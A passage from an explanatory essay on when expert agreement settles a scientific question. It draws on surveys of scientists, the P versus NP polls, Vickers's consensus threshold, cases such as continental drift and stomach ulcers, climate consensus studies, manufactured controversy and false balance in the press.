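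The respondents were less sharply divided than the percentages suggest. Only 24% thought that their favourite interpretation was correct, while the rest called it adequate or merely the best or most useful one they knew. In about 6% of randomly chosen pairs, both respondents would think their favourite correct, and some of those pairs would share the same favourite. Most respondents were expressing a preference, which doesn't require thinking that everyone else is wrong.

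Copenhagen's lead isn't much evidence in its favour either. Physicists often learn it as students, and some of its critics told Gibney that many supporters had never examined it. If so, those supporters are much like Goldman's disciples, and their numbers add little evidence. Among respondents who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory, only 20% chose it.

The better reason to call the question open is that experiments have not distinguished between the interpretations, so physicists can disagree without anyone having made a mistake or missed a result. If they all came to support many worlds, the experimental evidence for it would be no stronger than it is now. Future experiments could still help, because some versions of spontaneous collapse modify the equations and so make slightly different predictions, and 58% of respondents thought that experiments would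 help decide between the viable approaches.

### How scientists respond to disagreement

Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked scientists how they react when experts disagree. Between January and April 2017 they recruited 3,367 people: 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts, 99 astrophysicists who work on cosmic rays, 697 undergraduates in Dublin and 1,914 alumni of the University at Buffalo. They invited each participant to complete one of two questionnaires, either on the causes of disagreement or on how people should respond to it. The astrophysicists answered questions about cosmic ray physics, and everyone else answered questions about climate science.

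The table gives average answers from the second questionnaire. The scale for the amount of disagreement runs from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal), and the scale for the other items runs from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), with 4 as neutral.

| Item | Climate scientists | Policy experts | Undergraduates | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of disagreement among experts | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
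| Equally informed experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Persistent disagreement may mean that the methods are unreliable | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Disagreement from equally informed people sometimes makes me less confident | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| An expert's dissent from the dominant view usually makes me wonder how well informed she is | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

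The astrophysicists leaned towards conciliation and the climate scientists towards steadfastness. Beebe and colleagues suggest that the groups differ partly because cosmic ray physicists have more uncertainty and larger gaps in their data. When the first questionnaire asked about causes of disagreement, astrophysicists rated difficulty in getting the right data 3.0 out of 4, compared with 2.1 among climate scientists. They rated political ideology 0.9, compared with 2.5 among climate scientists and 3.3 among alumni. If each group is right about its own field, disagreement is better evidence of an open question in cosmic ray physics than in climate science.

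How much disagreement the scientists reported may depend on which question they had in mind, because the questionnaires asked about climate change in general. Atmospheric scientists reported more disagreement than ecologists did. Beebe and colleagues suggest that an ecologist may think of whether the planet is warming, which her colleagues don't dispute, while an atmospheric physicist may think of how much it would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, on which models differ. American climate experts reported less disagreement than those from other countries. The Americans may have been thinking of a more basic question, or they may have felt pressure to play down disagreements that political opponents could exploit.

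The participants were volunteers, mostly recruited through mailing lists and university e-mails, so the averages may not represent their professions or the public. The results still show that scientists don't all treat disagreement the same way, and that the difference is not just temperament. A conciliationist could approve of both groups, since she asks people to give ground only to their peers. The media often present people who know little about climate science as experts on it.

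But the climate scientists were inclined to doubt a dissenting expert's knowledge because of the dissent. This can be sensible when the evidence is already overwhelming. However, scientists who did this habitually would never regard anyone who disagreed with them as a peer, and a geologist who did so in 1912 could have dismissed Wegener without looking at his evidence.

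## When agreement among experts settles a question

Nearly everyone who has worked seriously on P versus NP expects that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled his field on the question three times and reports the latest results in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, 2019).

| Poll | Respondents | Expected P ≠ NP | Expected P ≠ NP, among those who chose "equal" or "unequal" |
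|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 88% |

The rise from 61% to 88% comes almost entirely from people no longer saying they don't know, so it doesn't necessarily show a growing consensus. In the first poll 22 people gave that answer and in the last nobody did, perhaps because Gasarch had switched to an online form that offered only yes and no. Among the 2019 respondents he knew had thought hard about the problem, 99% expected P and NP to differ.

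Their main evidence is that no one has found a fast method for any *NP-complete* problem, though people have looked since the early 1970s. There are thousands of these problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The failed search is some evidence, but complexity theorists have been surprised before. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that two classes of problems were the same, when most of their colleagues had expected them to differ. Mathematicians have also guessed correctly, and *Guess Which Way?* (2024) gives the example of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map.

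Experts can agree on an answer without agreeing that the evidence has established it. Most of Gasarch's respondents think P does not equal NP, but they differ over how certain this is. Lance Fortnow seems to regard the question as all but settled, since he compared people who think P equals NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. Gasarch, however, names Donald Knuth, a founder of the study of algorithms, among the serious people who think the two are equal. Dmytro Taranovsky shares the majority's view but seems to regard the question as open, because he thinks nobody fundamentally understands computation and that substantial uncertainty therefore remains.

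### What else could explain an agreement

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that people who can't check a claim themselves may infer it from expert agreement when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. This means they first have to rule out the other explanations.

Experts might be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. The available evidence might mislead all of them, or they might share a prejudice. They might also agree in public for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller takes an example from the philosopher John Beatty. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report for the National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. They hid their considerable disagreement about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for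 themselves, and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty.

Miller proposes three conditions that, when all are met, make such explanations unlikely. One is that the experts share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, because otherwise they may have agreed only on wording. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates endorsed a document with key terms, such as "reproductive rights", that each could interpret differently. The experts needn't agree about everything, though. Physicists' agreement on the equations of quantum mechanics can support those equations, but not any one interpretation of them.

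Different lines of evidence must also appear to converge. If all the evidence comes from one technique, a flaw in that technique may explain why everyone reached the same conclusion. A pattern that biologists see through several types of microscope is much less likely to be an artefact of one of them. Miller asks only for apparent convergence, because scientists have several respectable ways of weighing mixed evidence, which can give different results. But he requires that the experts not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to point the other way.

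His remaining condition is social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, which both epidemiologists and chemists support with studies. The agreement stops being convincing once one learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. A group whose members have different employers, backgrounds and habits is less likely to agree just because they share an interest. Diversity also partly protects against biases that nobody has thought of, much as random assignment in a drug trial balances unknown differences between patients.

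The agreement that P and NP differ meets the condition of shared standards very well, since complexity theorists define both classes exactly. It meets the condition of varied evidence less well, because it depends so heavily on the failed search for a fast method. Miller treats his conditions as matters of degree, so this agreement gives an outsider a fairly good reason to expect that P and NP differ, though not a proof. When an agreement fails his conditions, it gives outsiders no additional reason to believe the claim, but he points out that the claim may still be true and the experts may have excellent reasons for it.

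The laypeople Miller wants to help would have trouble applying the convergence condition. They can find out whether toxicologists and epidemiologists reached the same conclusion by different methods, but they are much less likely to notice evidence that both groups have overlooked.

### Vickers's 95% threshold

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* that some scientific claims will last as long as science does. He proposes a test for such claims that doesn't require assessing the evidence. In the book's opening chapter, *What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022), he says a claim passes if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. Writing for Oxford University Press (2022), he adds that the agreement must be "born of scientific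 labour".

According to *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, Vickers sets the evidence itself aside because he thinks no scientist could master everything that bears on such a claim. He also thinks a scientist who tried would still see the evidence from a single, possibly biased, perspective.

The words "scientific fact" matter because experts can believe a claim without considering it established. Well over 95% of Gasarch's experts believe that P and NP differ, so the claim would pass a threshold for belief alone. But presumably few of them would call it an established fact, so it fails the test.

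Vickers's main argument is that no claim meeting his conditions has ever been overturned. This is hard to check, because nobody polled scientists in 1880 about the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, though almost all physicists accepted it. Vickers can correctly reply that physicists at the time were few, mostly European and socially alike. But the same was true of most scientific communities before the middle of the twentieth century, so his test has had less time to fail than the whole history of science. There is also a danger that whenever a consensus collapses, its critics will decide afterwards that the community was not diverse enough.

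### Asking 20,000 scientists

Vickers would like researchers to measure scientific agreement routinely. Coda Story reports that for his first trial, in June 2022, he e-mailed scientists at Durham to ask whether colours exist only in people's minds. He expected a consensus, but his e-mail started an argument about what the question meant.

A year later he tried a simpler statement. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) describe how 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to the statement that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Nearly everyone received a short personal e-mail from someone at their own institution, with a link to that single statement. The five possible answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to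 "strongly agree".

6,807 scientists responded, a rate of 33.9%, and 93.2% of them agreed or strongly agreed. A recent survey of scientists on research integrity had a response rate of 7%, and one on the origin of COVID-19 had a rate of 14.8%.

This 93.2% is below the 95% that Vickers's test requires, so if the test is read literally, COVID-19's viral cause does not count as an established fact. That would be absurd, since researchers had sequenced the virus by January 2020. Some of the other 6.8% chose "neutral". Vickers and colleagues suggest others may have thought that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or that calling the virus the cause leaves out patients' other illnesses.

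The wording seems to have made a large difference in Argentina. At CONICET, the country's main public research organisation, only 78% agreed. The team later e-mailed scientists there again with a Spanish statement that scientific evidence shows a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of the 143 who answered agreed.

Vickers and colleagues propose treating 93% as a baseline, so a later survey with similar wording would not have to exceed 93% to show a solid consensus. This is sensible, but it means nobody can apply the 95% threshold without knowing the survey's wording.

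Agreement also fell with later replies, from 95.2% among the first 4,505 scientists to respond to about 89% among the rest. If reluctant respondents agree less, those who never replied may agree even less, so a survey with a low response rate may exaggerate a consensus. Specialisation made little difference for such a well-known claim, and agreement among physicists was 93.5%.

In the Coda Story article, the philosopher James Ladyman objected to polling scientists at all. He said that scientists reach consensus through conferences, meetings and publications, and that an institution that wants to take a position usually appoints a committee to write a report instead of polling its members. A committee can give a fuller explanation of a difficult question than a poll can. But the geneticists of 1956 hid how much they disagreed when they wrote their report, and an anonymous poll would have made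 that harder.

In February 2024 Vickers used the same method to ask astrobiologists whether at least basic life probably exists somewhere beyond the Earth. Of the 44.6% who responded, 86.5% agreed. Vickers and his co-authors published the results in 2025. Nobody has detected any such life, so the respondents had to rely mostly on the enormous number of planets and on arguments about how easily life begins. Even unanimous agreement would have shown only that experts think life elsewhere is likely.

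By January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), and its organisers were still looking for money to make it permanent.

### How disputes end

A poll can show that experts agree, but not how they came to agree. In a 1987 essay, *Scientific Controversy and Its Termination*, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways a scientific controversy can end.

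In *resolution*, the participants come to agree because of the evidence and arguments. In *closure*, something else stops the dispute, such as a government's order, a loss of funding or the authority of a powerful professor. The Soviet academy's endorsement of Lysenko closed the country's debate about heredity without resolving it. In *abandonment*, people stop arguing because they lose interest, retire or die. For example, a dispute between two historians over who wrote an anonymous poem may end with them because none of their students care about it.

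Only resolution shows that the evidence decided the question. Stalin's support would have ended the debate in Lysenko's favour whether or not Lysenko was right about heredity, and the historians would have retired no matter who wrote the poem. But some disputes end in more than one way. A few opponents of a theory may die unconvinced while most of their younger colleagues accept it because of new experiments. Whether such a dispute was resolved depends on why the younger scientists changed their minds.

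### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had moved, pointing out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together and that matching rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists in the United States and Britain rejected his theory for decades, partly because he could not convincingly explain what could move a continent. An American student in 1950 might have found that everyone in her department rejected the theory.

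Her professors' agreement does badly by both Miller's and Vickers's standards. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss drift as hopeless, while scientists elsewhere, including South Africa, were more open to it. So there was no international consensus. The matching fossils and rocks also seemed to support drift, and Miller says experts must not ignore such contrary evidence. The student could have learned of both problems from the South African geologist Alexander du Toit's 1937 book, a long defence of drift.

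Even the American opposition to continental drift was less firm than it sounded. Vickers and colleagues quote the geologist Arthur Mirsky, who recalled that he took a hard line to needle supporters of drift, though his real view was "more moderate, questioning". Anyone who judged opinion by what people said at meetings would have counted him as a firm opponent.

Geologists eventually resolved the dispute over continental drift. In the 1960s they found matching magnetic stripes in the rock on either side of mid-ocean ridges, which made sense if new sea floor was forming there and spreading outwards. Studies of earthquakes and of magnetism in old rocks on land supported the same picture. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers points out that scientists later developed instruments that could track the movement directly. He uses this to answer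 sceptics who think that agreement on drift might have been groupthink. It is a good answer in this case, but most consensuses never get such a direct check.

### Stomach ulcers

The ulcer case is more troubling, because the agreement was wide and lasted about thirty years. From the mid-1950s, doctors generally believed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. The Australian doctor Barry Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren thought a bacterium was responsible, and in 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of it to try to change people's minds. They received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

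Miller argues that several separate influences kept the mistaken consensus going. Palmer, a prominent scientist, had published a paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the bacterial theory, and the theory's supporters had much lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Drug companies had little reason to promote the theory because they earned more from patients who needed acid treatment for years than from patients cured by a course of antibiotics.

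The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, knowledge is likely to be the best explanation for the agreement, since people with different biases are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Miller argues against this with the ulcer case, in which physiologists, senior gastroenterologists and drug companies all favoured the acid theory, for different reasons. Miller therefore asks for varied evidence as well as varied people.

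Applying his own conditions gives the right answer on ulcers, but mainly in hindsight. Doctors had occasionally reported bacteria in human stomachs since the nineteenth century, and John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s. A patient who asked around in 1975 would probably have heard about neither. She would have heard that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers. They did, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

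It is also unclear whether the doctors were unreasonable. Miller notes that the philosopher Paul Thagard attributes the delay to the evidence and says the bacterial theory was not very coherent until the mid-1980s. If Thagard is right, a careful doctor in 1975 could have accepted the acid theory without bias. Vickers would probably doubt that 95% of gastroenterologists worldwide would have called the acid theory a fact, and nobody seems to have asked them. Either way, someone who relied on the experts' agreement in 1975 would have been wrong about ulcers and would have had no easy way to find out.

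This dispute was also resolved. Trials showed that ulcers seldom returned after antibiotics had killed the bacteria, and in 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who were infected.

### Human-caused climate change

A well-known figure for scientific consensus comes from a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues of 11,944 abstracts of papers on global warming or global climate change from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers judged that 3,896 abstracts endorsed the claim that humans are causing global warming, 78 rejected it, 40 were uncertain about it and 7,930 took no position. Among the 4,014 that took a position or expressed uncertainty, 97.1% endorsed the claim. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers and got almost the same result, 97.2%.

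Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry did a similar study in 2021. They found 88,125 papers on climate published since 2012, drew 3,000 at random and set aside 282 that weren't really about the climate. Of the other 2,718, they rated 892 as endorsing human-caused warming, 4 as sceptical and 1,822 as taking no position. They also searched the full collection for words that sceptics tend to use and found 28 sceptical papers.

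About two-thirds of the abstracts in each study didn't mention the cause of warming, so the percentage depends partly on how those papers are counted. Cook's team left them out. Lynas's team counted every paper that wasn't sceptical as part of the consensus and reported 99.85%. If Lynas's team had left those papers out too, the figure would have been 892 out of 896, or 99.6%.

The geologist James Powell defends including papers that state no position on the cause of warming, because authors don't bother to affirm what everyone in their field accepts. Few geology papers state that plate tectonics is true, for example. He has a point, but some of these papers may be about subjects such as the effects of warming on crops, and their authors may have no special knowledge of its cause. Leaving the papers out is safer and hardly changes the result.

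Critics led by David Legates said that only 41 of Cook's 11,944 abstracts, or 0.3%, explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. This figure is a misleading measure of opinion, because researchers summarizing a study of Arctic ice have little reason to say how much of the warming humans caused. But the criticism exposes an ambiguity of the kind that Miller's condition on shared standards is meant to catch. Cook counted abstracts as endorsements even if they only implied a human cause or didn't quantify it, and agreement that humans have caused some warming is weaker than agreement that they have caused most of it.

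Asking scientists directly avoids this problem. In *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, quotes Pew's summary that almost all climate scientists think the planet is warming and that human activity is mostly responsible. Only 48% of the Americans Pew surveyed chose that answer, after decades of campaigns against the consensus. Surveys of scientists have their own gaps. According to Coda Story, the best attempt to measure scientific opinion on the question had 2,780 respondents, nearly all in Western countries.

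The scientists' agreement is convincing mainly because very different kinds of evidence support it. Laboratory measurements show that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. The mix of carbon isotopes in the air shows that the extra carbon dioxide comes largely from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as one would expect if greenhouse gases, rather than a brighter Sun, were responsible. The counts of endorsements don't show why the scientists agree. One laboratory can publish twenty papers that all depend on the same measurements, so the 3,896 endorsements don't amount to that many independent findings.

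Conflicting interests also make collusion an unlikely explanation for the agreement. Government representatives, including those from oil-exporting countries, approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and those countries would have gained a good deal from a credible case that humans weren't responsible. Whether humans have caused most of the recent warming is therefore a settled question, and it would be just as settled if the right figure for the consensus were 95% or 99.9%.

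### Whether consensus rewards conformity

If a high level of agreement shows that a question is settled, a field can make a question count as settled by getting rid of people who disagree. It might refuse to hire them, reject their papers or make them afraid to speak. Miller's example of a genuine consensus is that HIV causes AIDS, but he also says that mainstream scientists suppress and marginalise the few who deny it, which invites the suspicion that the agreement was produced in this way.

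Miller calculates that if 100 people each had a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there would be only about a 0.6% chance that all of them would accept it, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 would. This assumes that they decide independently, which scientists don't quite do, but perfect agreement on a complicated matter should still make an outsider wonder whether some people are keeping quiet.

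The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018) that experts' disagreement on some issues can make their agreement on others in the same field more credible. Suppose an outsider thinks a field is equally likely to be open or conformist, and expects to see lively disputes in 90% of open fields and 20% of conformist ones. If she sees lively disputes in this field, she should raise the probability that it is open from 50% to about 82%. When its members do agree, she has more reason to think that the evidence persuaded them. Climate scientists, for instance, argue about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause and how clouds will respond, so they evidently don't agree just to avoid conflict.

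In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore defend dissent on the disputed question itself. They argue that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of its deliberation, and that deliberation is better when a minority raises objections the others can't simply dismiss. They recommend that the minority agree to let the majority's conclusion stand as the group's position, and that the group report the disagreement openly. If the geneticists of 1956 had done this, readers would have known which of their claims about radiation they all accepted.

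These arguments answer much of the objection, but they don't make every dissenter useful. A spokesman paid by a company to deny a finding whatever the evidence tells outsiders nothing about how well the field has tested it. A sincere dissenter helps only if the others answer him. The biologist Peter Duesberg, the best-known scientist to deny that HIV causes AIDS, blamed drugs and other factors. But from 1996 doctors treated patients with combinations of drugs that stop HIV from multiplying, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply wherever people could get this treatment. Outsiders would have had reason to worry if the only case against Duesberg had been that journal editors had stopped considering his arguments.

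## Manufactured controversy and false balance

In December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York to decide how to respond to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Studies of patients had linked the two since 1950, and researchers had just reported that mice developed tumours when cigarette tar was painted on their skin. The companies hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the campaign that followed and how others later used its methods against findings on acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate.

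### How the tobacco companies kept the question open

The companies began by paying for science. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into tobacco and health. Much of the money went to respectable work on other causes of disease. As long as this research continued, the companies could say that scientists were still investigating, even if it never showed that cigarettes were safe. Funding it also helped them get to know researchers who might testify for them in court.

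The tobacco companies also asked for a degree of proof that nobody could provide. They asked why most smokers never got lung cancer and why some people who had never smoked did. These were reasonable questions with good answers, since smoking makes the disease far more likely without making it certain, and it isn't the only cause. But the companies could follow each answer with another question, because no study of human beings can exclude every alternative explanation. They did not ask for the same degree of proof before suggesting other causes.

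Tobacco companies appealed to journalists' sense of fairness. In 1954 their research committee sent a booklet called *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy* to more than 170,000 doctors and thousands of people in the press. Industry representatives also asked editors and broadcasters for balanced coverage. A reporter who agreed would quote an epidemiologist and then someone who doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer, and readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly divided.

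Some honest scientists still had doubts in 1954, which made the campaign plausible at first. But the companies continued it long after people in their own industry had stopped believing it. Three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and company offices in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met thought smoking caused lung cancer. In a 1969 memo quoted in Ceccarelli's *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010), someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", explaining that it was the best way to compete with what the public took to be fact and also a means of "establishing a controversy".

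### When a controversy is manufactured

In *Manufactured scientific controversy* (2011), Leah Ceccarelli, who studies the rhetoric of science, compares three campaigns: against the evidence for global warming, against the finding that HIV causes AIDS, and for teaching intelligent design. By her definition, people manufacture a scientific controversy when they tell the public that scientists are still debating a question on which scientists overwhelmingly agree. Some do it to delay a policy, as the tobacco companies did, and others to promote a new one, such as teaching intelligent design as a rival to evolution.

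People who manufacture a controversy make false claims about what scientists believe, whether or not they are also wrong about nature. Someone who openly contradicts a consensus isn't doing this, even if she turns out to be mistaken. Barry Marshall told gastroenterologists that they were wrong about ulcers, but he didn't tell patients that gastroenterologists were evenly split. Because the definition depends on how many scientists hold a view, showing that a controversy is manufactured supports the consensus only when scientists' agreement is good evidence that they are right. A drug company that falsely claimed in 1975 that specialists were divided over ulcers would have been manufacturing a controversy, even though the specialists' shared view was wrong.

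Scientists who face such a campaign look dogmatic if they refuse to debate, but if they agree, the audience may assume that there are two equally strong sides. In *Creating Controversy About Science And Technology* (2006), Ceccarelli recalls that scientists declined to debate supporters of intelligent design for her course on public debate because there was no scientific controversy, so her students never heard why biologists reject the criticisms of evolution. It isn't clear that debating is worse than refusing. In *To debate or not debate?* (2018), Morin had 208 students read debates with sceptics about evolution, climate change or genetically modified food, and the effects on their views depended on the issue.

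### Telling it from honest dissent

Knowing who paid for dissent may not be enough to show what is wrong with it. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, discuss an American think tank's offer of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They think something was wrong with the offer, but they don't think the motive behind it explains what. Scientists who want money or fame often do good work, and competition for credit spreads them over more lines of research. Some people who deny climate change sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can seldom establish anyone's motives. R. A. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, but he seems to have sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer.

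Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research guards against mistakes that would hurt producers, at the price of more mistakes that would hurt the public.
- The two kinds of mistake fall largely on different people.

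They illustrate the conditions about standards and risk with bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies linked low doses to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. Using this strain made companies less likely to lose a harmless product and people more likely to go on consuming a harmful one. It also broke a rule of toxicology, that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

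Bad research on an obscure question does little damage because nobody has a reason to promote it, but when a lot of money is at stake, scientists may have to answer the same poor objection for years. In 2005, after two critics who were not climate scientists attacked a graph of past temperatures by Michael Mann and two colleagues, a congressman demanded details of Mann's funding, his computer code and his research history. Mann had to hire lawyers. A National Academy of Sciences report later supported the work, though with less confidence about the centuries before 1600. Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that such attacks make other scientists understate their conclusions. They have some testimony for this but admit that the effect needs more investigation.

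The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think tests like this don't work as intended. In a 2018 book that Miller discusses in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they point out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, are acting against the interests of drug companies. The conditions about producers therefore miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. Missing these cases doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, but it makes the test less useful. The condition about standards is hard to apply because opponents often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, with one group seeing a signal in the data where the other sees noise.

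In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, they argue instead for building warranted trust between scientists and laypeople, so that bad dissent does less damage.

A field risks silencing useful critics. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities when he criticised anti-smoking groups for exaggerating what second-hand smoke does to the heart. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, Siegel writes that people accused him of taking tobacco money and that he was expelled from a policy mailing list. If his own account of the dispute is accurate, Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would have protected him unless someone had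 shown that his research broke a standard. His accusers seem to have used the much cruder test of whether his conclusion would please the tobacco industry.

Nash replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving harmful dissent alone can also be dangerous, so targeting it is sometimes the best option. She is surely right about some cases, but a lot depends on what "targeting" involves. Disclosing who paid for a study leaves readers free to judge it, but expelling its author from a discussion does not.

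Miller tries to repair the test, partly by asking whether the research could have produced the unwelcome result. He describes a company researcher who found that nearly all the ladybirds he fed genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. We can see that this was a bad experiment without knowing the researcher's motives. The same question can be asked of studies that support the consensus.

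Outsiders can also watch for people who change their standard of proof when it suits them. Ceccarelli cites Thabo Mbeki, who once argued that it was unethical to deny AIDS patients even unproven drugs. Later, as president of South Africa, he withheld HIV drugs, saying the science was uncertain. A switch like this is a better reason for suspicion than mere disagreement with most scientists, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since people do change their minds.

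### What false balance does to readers

A reporter can unintentionally give the same impression as a campaign. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Among those that addressed whether humans were responsible, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Another 35% covered both but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it.

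The count probably overstates the fault a little. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected scientists to need at least another decade to detect human-caused warming unequivocally, and it first reported a discernible human influence in 1995. A balanced article was therefore more defensible in 1990 than in 2002. Balance is also appropriate when experts really are divided, as the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) says they are over the health effects of vaping. Maxwell Boykoff later found that false balance on human-caused warming had largely disappeared from leading American newspapers by 2006.

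Counting articles doesn't show what readers conclude from them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used the real votes of a panel of economists to test whether a dissenting quotation is harmless when readers are also told how few experts agree with it. Each participant saw one of four statements and the percentages of the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Some participants also saw a short comment from an economist on each side.

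| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

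Among the 393 participants in the final sample, reading the comments reduced how much agreement people saw among the economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but made little difference on the other two statements. On the two statements with strong agreement, people who had read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

All the participants could see the votes, so the comments should not have changed their answers. For example, Koehler asked how likely it was that two economists from the panel would share an opinion. For the carbon tax, the vote shares give a probability of 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, whatever any one economist writes. The dissenting comments were also not especially persuasive. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares conceded that higher fares were "probably a good policy".

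In three similar experiments, participants estimated films' overall scores from the number of critics who had liked or disliked each one. Those who also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so pay attention to it. Koehler suspects the effect would be stronger in ordinary news, where a quotation is more vivid than a number. But he tested online volunteers on subjects few of them cared about, so people with firm opinions might react differently.

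He also measured what people thought experts believed, which can change much more than people's own beliefs. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This brought their estimates of the consensus closer to the truth by 0.47 standard deviations, but it strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that 88% of the scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

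The participants came from online convenience samples and read one short message, so the experiment can't show what years of repetition would do. If false balance works in a similar way, a single article probably misleads readers about how much the experts agree without changing many minds about the climate. Koehler's results suggest that stating how many experts hold each view only partly corrects the impression. An editor could correct it fully by leaving the dissenter out, but that would be a mistake if the question were open.

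### The origin of SARS-CoV-2

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The following month, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues argued in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that the virus had not been engineered and said they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible.

The evidence against deliberate engineering was fairly good. The virus bound well to human cells, but not in the way a designer using the computer models of the time would have chosen, and related viruses in pangolins had a similar binding site. The evidence against an accident was much weaker. Of the first 41 patients whom doctors described, 27 had been to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, but nobody had found an infected animal there. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied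 bat coronaviruses, and outside scientists had not seen its records. Showing that the virus was natural could not rule out an accident, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus from a bat sample.

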